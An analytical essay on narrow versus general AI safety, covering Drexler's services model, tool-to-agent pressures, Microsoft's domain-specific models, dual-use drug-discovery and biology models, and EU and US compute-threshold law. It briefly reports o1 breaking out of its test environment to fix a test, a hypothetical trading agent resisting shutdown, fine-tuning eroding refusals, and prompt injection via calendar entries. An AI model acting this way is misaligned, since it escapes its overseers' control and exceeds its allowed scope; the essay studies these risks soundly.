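Drexler doubts that competition will force leaders to give up control. He argues that speed matters in missile defence or share trading, but quality matters more in strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer leaders excellent options to choose from, so he expects senior people to keep their authority. This seems more convincing for presidents than for middle managers, whose employers may want to save the cost of their salaries.

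Something also has to coordinate the services, and Ngo worries that this overseer would need broad knowledge, long-term plans and control over everything else. He expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, so they would still disagree about how much performance the system would lose that way. The home-automation trial offers a little evidence on this, as the system completed fewer requests when local models planned and wrote code as well as handling routine calls.

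Ngo's final objection, which he holds less confidently, is that researchers should concentrate on unbounded agents even if services arrive first, because the agents are more dangerous. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 removed by reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths. These percentages are illustrative, so the argument depends on the actual size of the two risks and how much research could reduce each.

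### Why tools may become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool, in his sense, recommends an action to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but a person does the driving. The difference can be small in practice, since a developer may only have to connect a tool's output to a control to turn it into an agent.

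Branwen's economic argument is that waiting for people wastes the machine's speed. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a trader accounts for half the time each decision takes, faster software can at most double the speed of decisions.

People may also come to add little to the narrow systems they work with. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

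He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to compute can learn more from the same resources. Because an agent can always decline to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

Drexler has good replies to parts of this. His services can include agents with bounded tasks, and he accepts that machines will control fast, tactical actions. One service can choose the training data for another without the two becoming a single agent. The time limit also matters less for slow work. For example, a week of human review adds little delay to a two-year drug trial.

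Developers still face commercial pressure to build systems that act, because customers often want a result rather than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point and adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like. It cites, among other examples, OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example shows a model taking an unexpected step to complete its assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that the model had goals of its own.

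A tool can cause trouble even if it has no goals. Branwen notes that route-planning apps can make traffic worse when many drivers follow their advice, even if each driver gets the route that looks fastest.

### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

In November 2025, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposed systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", rather than an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. Suleyman was firmer in a commentary reprinted by interest.co.nz, writing that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

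Microsoft was also trying to build frontier models. According to Fortune (2025), Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new team as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in that race. Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* reports that in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft was level with the state of the art of a few months earlier.

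Microsoft's products so far mix general and specialised models. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026) lists seven new models, including image, voice, transcription and coding models and MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model. Foley reports in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) that by August the superintelligence team under Ali Farhadi was building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. Tuning a general model in this way may not remove its other abilities.

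Medicine provides the most detailed results. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents acting as doctors. One questions the patient, another orders tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult simulated cases in a study in *Science*, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists working alone with reference material. The study didn't include the specialists who would normally handle such cases.

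The agents run on other companies' general models, and most of the improvement came from those models getting better. The table shows the share of difficult cases each model got right.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

In emergency cases, coordination made almost no difference with GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The results for difficult cases give some support to Drexler's idea that services can improve one another's work by checking it. But they measure diagnostic accuracy in a simulation, not whether a domain-specific system is less likely to escape human control. MAI-DxO has a narrow job, but the models inside it can still write code or fiction. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, plan to release a base model for health care in 2027, but Punto Informatico gives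 no results for it yet.

### Abilities, goals and understanding

The claim that narrow systems have fewer abilities holds well for a network trained for only one job, such as detecting faults in a factory. Drexler expected optimisation to remove unneeded abilities from other systems too, but it is often cheaper to fine-tune a general model and leave its other abilities in place.

Whether a system pursues goals of its own probably depends less on its subject than on how open-ended its task is. The chess program Stockfish plans many moves ahead with superhuman skill, but nothing after the end of the game affects its choices. A program told to make as much money as possible by trading shares also has a narrow subject, but in theory it could benefit from gaining more capital, obtaining secret information or preventing anyone from switching it off. Drexler calls such agents money-maximisers and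 says they present particularly difficult problems.

The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can also change a general model's behaviour outside the subject it was trained on. A company can't assume that a model has no harmful tendencies just because the company trained it for one job.

Drexler expects the inner workings of neural networks to remain hard to interpret, even in narrow systems, but argues that developers can control the information and computing power each network receives. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have. This protection is much weaker for a service built on a language model that has already learned from a large part of the internet.

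A narrow task makes a system easier to test if the task has a clear standard for correct answers. Forecasts from GraphCast, a weather model, are easy to check against the actual weather, even though it is hard to explain from the model's parameters why it predicted rain. The outputs of some other narrow systems are harder to check than a chatbot's. Most people can tell when a chatbot has insulted a customer, but even a chemist may need to test a newly designed molecule to know whether it is poisonous.

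### Specialised models in biology and chemistry

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) showed that a model intended to help find medicines could instead propose poisons. In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, so the toxicity of the new molecules was only a prediction. Making a weapon from one would also take materials, equipment and skill.

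The model had few abilities compared with a chatbot, which supports the claim that narrow systems can do less. But one of those abilities, predicting which molecules are likely to be poisonous, could contribute to very serious harm. It was also part of what made the model useful, because companies looking for safe medicines need those predictions. Limiting the model to chemistry does not reduce this risk.

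A later survey suggests that the problem isn't confined to one program. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe assessed 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). Although the tools are specialised, the index placed 13 of them, nearly a quarter, in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. The index rates the potential for misuse and doesn't show that anyone has caused harm with these tools.

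Some developers try to make biological models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. They found that it performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. But the weights are open, and Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. The restored ability was limited in their tests, so the exclusion may still hinder misuse. It also makes the model less useful for legitimate research on those viruses, such as vaccine development.

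Specialised biological models usually need much less computing power to train than frontier language models, so a law with a compute threshold may miss them.

These examples count against the claim that narrow systems do less damage, but they don't refute Drexler's main argument, that advanced AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. His report suggests that the choices an AI might make are a relatively manageable problem, but that people could still misuse AI. He warned that AI services could help people who intend harm, though he thought they could also help others detect and defend against it.

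Narrowing a system shortens the list of harms it can cause without limiting how bad each one can be. Suppose a general office assistant can fail in 20 ways, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1 million in damage. Its expected damage is $20,000 a year. If a narrow controller can fail in only one way, with the same chance of causing $100 million in damage, its expected damage is $100,000. (These figures are invented.)

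The severity of any harm depends more on what the system controls, how many people rely on it and whether anyone can stop it in time than on how narrow it is. Protections outside the model can also reduce the harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders, and a mechanical limit on a dam's gates can protect the town downstream whatever the software does.

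## How laws written around large models apply to small ones

Some AI laws apply to a model based on how much computing power was used to train it. Others apply to a product based on what people use it for, regardless of which model it contains. Small models usually fall below the thresholds in the strictest compute-based laws, but a hospital that uses a small model to handle drug doses has the same duties under use-based laws as one that uses a large model.

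### Compute limits in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The act describes a general-purpose model only in words, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

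California, New York and Illinois each set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law has applied since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does the same. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In each state, developers above the threshold have extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In Illinois, these will include yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

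The table applies these limits to the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | The model's training compute | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 7.2 times the limit | yes |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7.2% of the limit | no |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 0.72% of the limit | no |

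In the EU, the provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't have to find out whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The state laws wouldn't apply even if the provider earned $100 billion a year, because revenue matters only for developers already above the compute limit.

A small model can exceed the lower EU limit on training compute while a larger one falls below it. To justify the limit, the European Commission calculated the training compute of several small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the limit. Another with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it, because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text.

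Specialised models can fall outside the rules however much compute they use. The Commission's examples of such models include ones trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. A model that proposes toxic molecules would probably fall outside them too, since it doesn't generate language or perform a wide range of tasks. The state laws also cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

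The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A small model preinstalled on hundreds of millions of phones might have enough reach to qualify. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" capabilities rises over time, though, so a small model that matches last year's frontier does not meet this year's standard, even if it can do everything that worried regulators last year.

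### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model could in theory become the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that limit is

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens takes about

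6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The limit is 50,000 times the compute the company used, and the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit for a model like this one falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP, which is still about 7,000 times what the company used.

The rule is meant to spare the many European businesses that adapt existing models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who said companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". A relative limit also treats base models of different sizes alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications would exceed the limit today. A company that did exceed it would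 have to document only its own changes.

But the amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how it affects a model's safety. Qi and colleagues found that even a short run on harmless data can weaken refusals. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could in principle look beyond the compute figure. Even then, the loss of refusals in a model that never posed a systemic risk might not count as a significant change.

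New York has no separate compute threshold for companies that modify existing models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set such a threshold. A California State Assembly analysis puts it at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning on a model the bill already covered, about 40 times the compute used for all of the 8-billion-parameter model's training.

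### How distillation counts

A small model may get much of its ability from a teacher model that took far more compute to train. The European Commission lets developers leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. But for the 10²⁵ limit, they have to count the compute used to generate training data with the teacher, unless the data are publicly available. The count includes compute used for output they later discarded.

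Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters processes all 15 trillion tokens of the 8-billion-parameter model's training text. This adds 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 2.8 × 10²⁴, still well under the limit. With more than about 310 billion active parameters in the teacher, the total would pass 10²⁵, and the law would presume that an 8-billion-parameter model poses systemic risk. But if the same large teacher only wrote 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, it would add less than 1% to the student's own training compute. (The first two figures assume that a teacher's probabilities count in the same way as text it writes. The guidelines don't spell this out, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.)

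The Commission treats a provider's later work on its model as part of the same model's life cycle, and mentions distillation and quantisation in this context. A company that distils its own systemic-risk model might therefore have the same duties for the small version as for the original, while a competitor that distils the same model would not.

New York passed a rule aimed at distillation but repealed it before it took effect. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped this rule. The rule might not have covered the 8-billion-parameter model anyway. Training it takes about 400,000 hours on H100 chips at the chip speed the Commission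 uses in its examples, or $1.2 million at an assumed $3 an hour, although running a large teacher model could have pushed the cost past $5 million.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute limit to work. Small models often outperform older, larger ones because developers keep finding ways to improve a model with little extra training compute. Hooker wanted limits that change as new models come out, and regulators to combine compute with other measures of risk.

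In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate. More compute generally makes a general-purpose model more capable, and it is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler thought that tests of the selected models' abilities, rather than compute, should determine which precautions a developer has to take.

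These positions differ less than they seem to, because Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the limits and use other measures alongside them. But when a limit serves as a first filter, small models that fall below it get no closer look. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer can use 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model roughly as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP about 18 months earlier. To keep covering models of the same ability, the EU would have to cut its limit to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. The rules would then apply to many of the small companies that the filter was supposed to spare.

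The sixfold estimate may exaggerate the danger, since small models still hold far fewer facts than large ones, and some kinds of misuse depend on obscure knowledge. Compute is a sensible way to choose which new frontier models to examine first, but being below the compute limit is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

### Duties that depend on the use

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by what they do, regardless of model size. Some stand alone, such as software for recruitment, education or credit assessment. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Even a tiny network can therefore be high-risk if it ranks job applicants.

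The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make the system record what it does. The provider also has to write instructions, make human oversight possible, and make the system appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The list of hazards, test results and fallback in the hospital's argument for its prescription reader would supply much of the evidence needed to show that these requirements are met.

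None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 had postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028. Makers of medical devices still have duties under medical-device law during the delay.

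The act exempts some narrow systems from the high-risk category. A stand-alone system in one of the listed fields can qualify if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, and doesn't profile people. Copying a dose from a prescription into a database sounds like such a task, even though an error could kill someone. The exemption doesn't cover medical devices, and whether a prescription reader counts as one depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states.

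### Rules for changing a product after approval

Specialised models need frequent updates, but safety regulators have traditionally approved products that stay the same. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what could go wrong.

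For the prescription reader, a plan might allow retraining whenever the ordering software adopts a new format, provided the new version makes no serious errors on 30,000 fresh prescriptions. If the FDA authorised the plan, the maker wouldn't need to apply again to release a version that passed. Reading children's prescriptions would be a new use and would normally need a new application. Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a fresh assessment for changes that a provider planned and had assessed at the outset.

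In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in cars. It sets out how a manufacturer can derive safety requirements for an AI component from those for the whole vehicle, support them with evidence about data and testing, and keep monitoring the component on the road. It supplements older standards for faulty parts and for hazards that arise when every part works as designed. For example, a camera and its neural network might both be working normally and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

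The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most other products with digital parts, including phones, apps and home-automation systems, but excludes medical devices and cars. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix security flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

These updates cover security rather than quality. If someone can take over a home assistant by hiding instructions in a calendar entry, the manufacturer may well have to fix the flaw. If the assistant turns on the wrong heater, or an update makes its advice worse, the Cyber Resilience Act is unlikely to help.

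### Who has to hold the evidence

Suppose a developer releases the 8-billion-parameter model under an open-source licence. A software company fine-tunes it to read prescriptions and sells it in the EU as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and a hospital installs it. The table shows what each would have to hold under the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply.

| | Evidence required | What may be missing |
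|---|---|---|
| Base developer | copyright policy and summary of training data | safety tests and their results |
| Software company | list of hazards, test results, technical documentation and records of problems in use | how the developer trained and tested the base model |
| Hospital | logs under its control | errors that nobody noticed or reported |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models normally have to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, technical details and training data, but the Commission's list doesn't mention safety test results. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A company building on an exempt model may find a good model card on the download page, or only an automatically generated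 one.

The one-third rule means the software company isn't the provider of a general-purpose model. It is still the provider of the prescription reader, so it has to show that the whole system is safe, including a base model it didn't train. It can't recover the developer's missing records, but it can test the finished system for the hospital's use. If it compresses the model for the hospital's tablets after those tests, its documentation will describe a version the hospital never uses.

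The hospital has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It also has evidence that the company can't produce on its own, such as how often its pharmacists overlook a wrong dose. If the tablets store the logs locally and the hospital never collects them, nobody can compare errors across wards. A hospital that retrains the model, or starts using it for children, may become the provider of a new high-risk system and have to produce the company's share of the evidence as well.

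Information about defects also has to pass from the base developer to the software company and the hospital. If the developer later discovers that its model often misreads decimal points, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require it to report this as a serious incident, because that duty applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer also may not know who downloaded the model. The software company therefore needs a record of exactly which base file it used and someone to watch for warnings about that file, and the hospital can require both in its contract.
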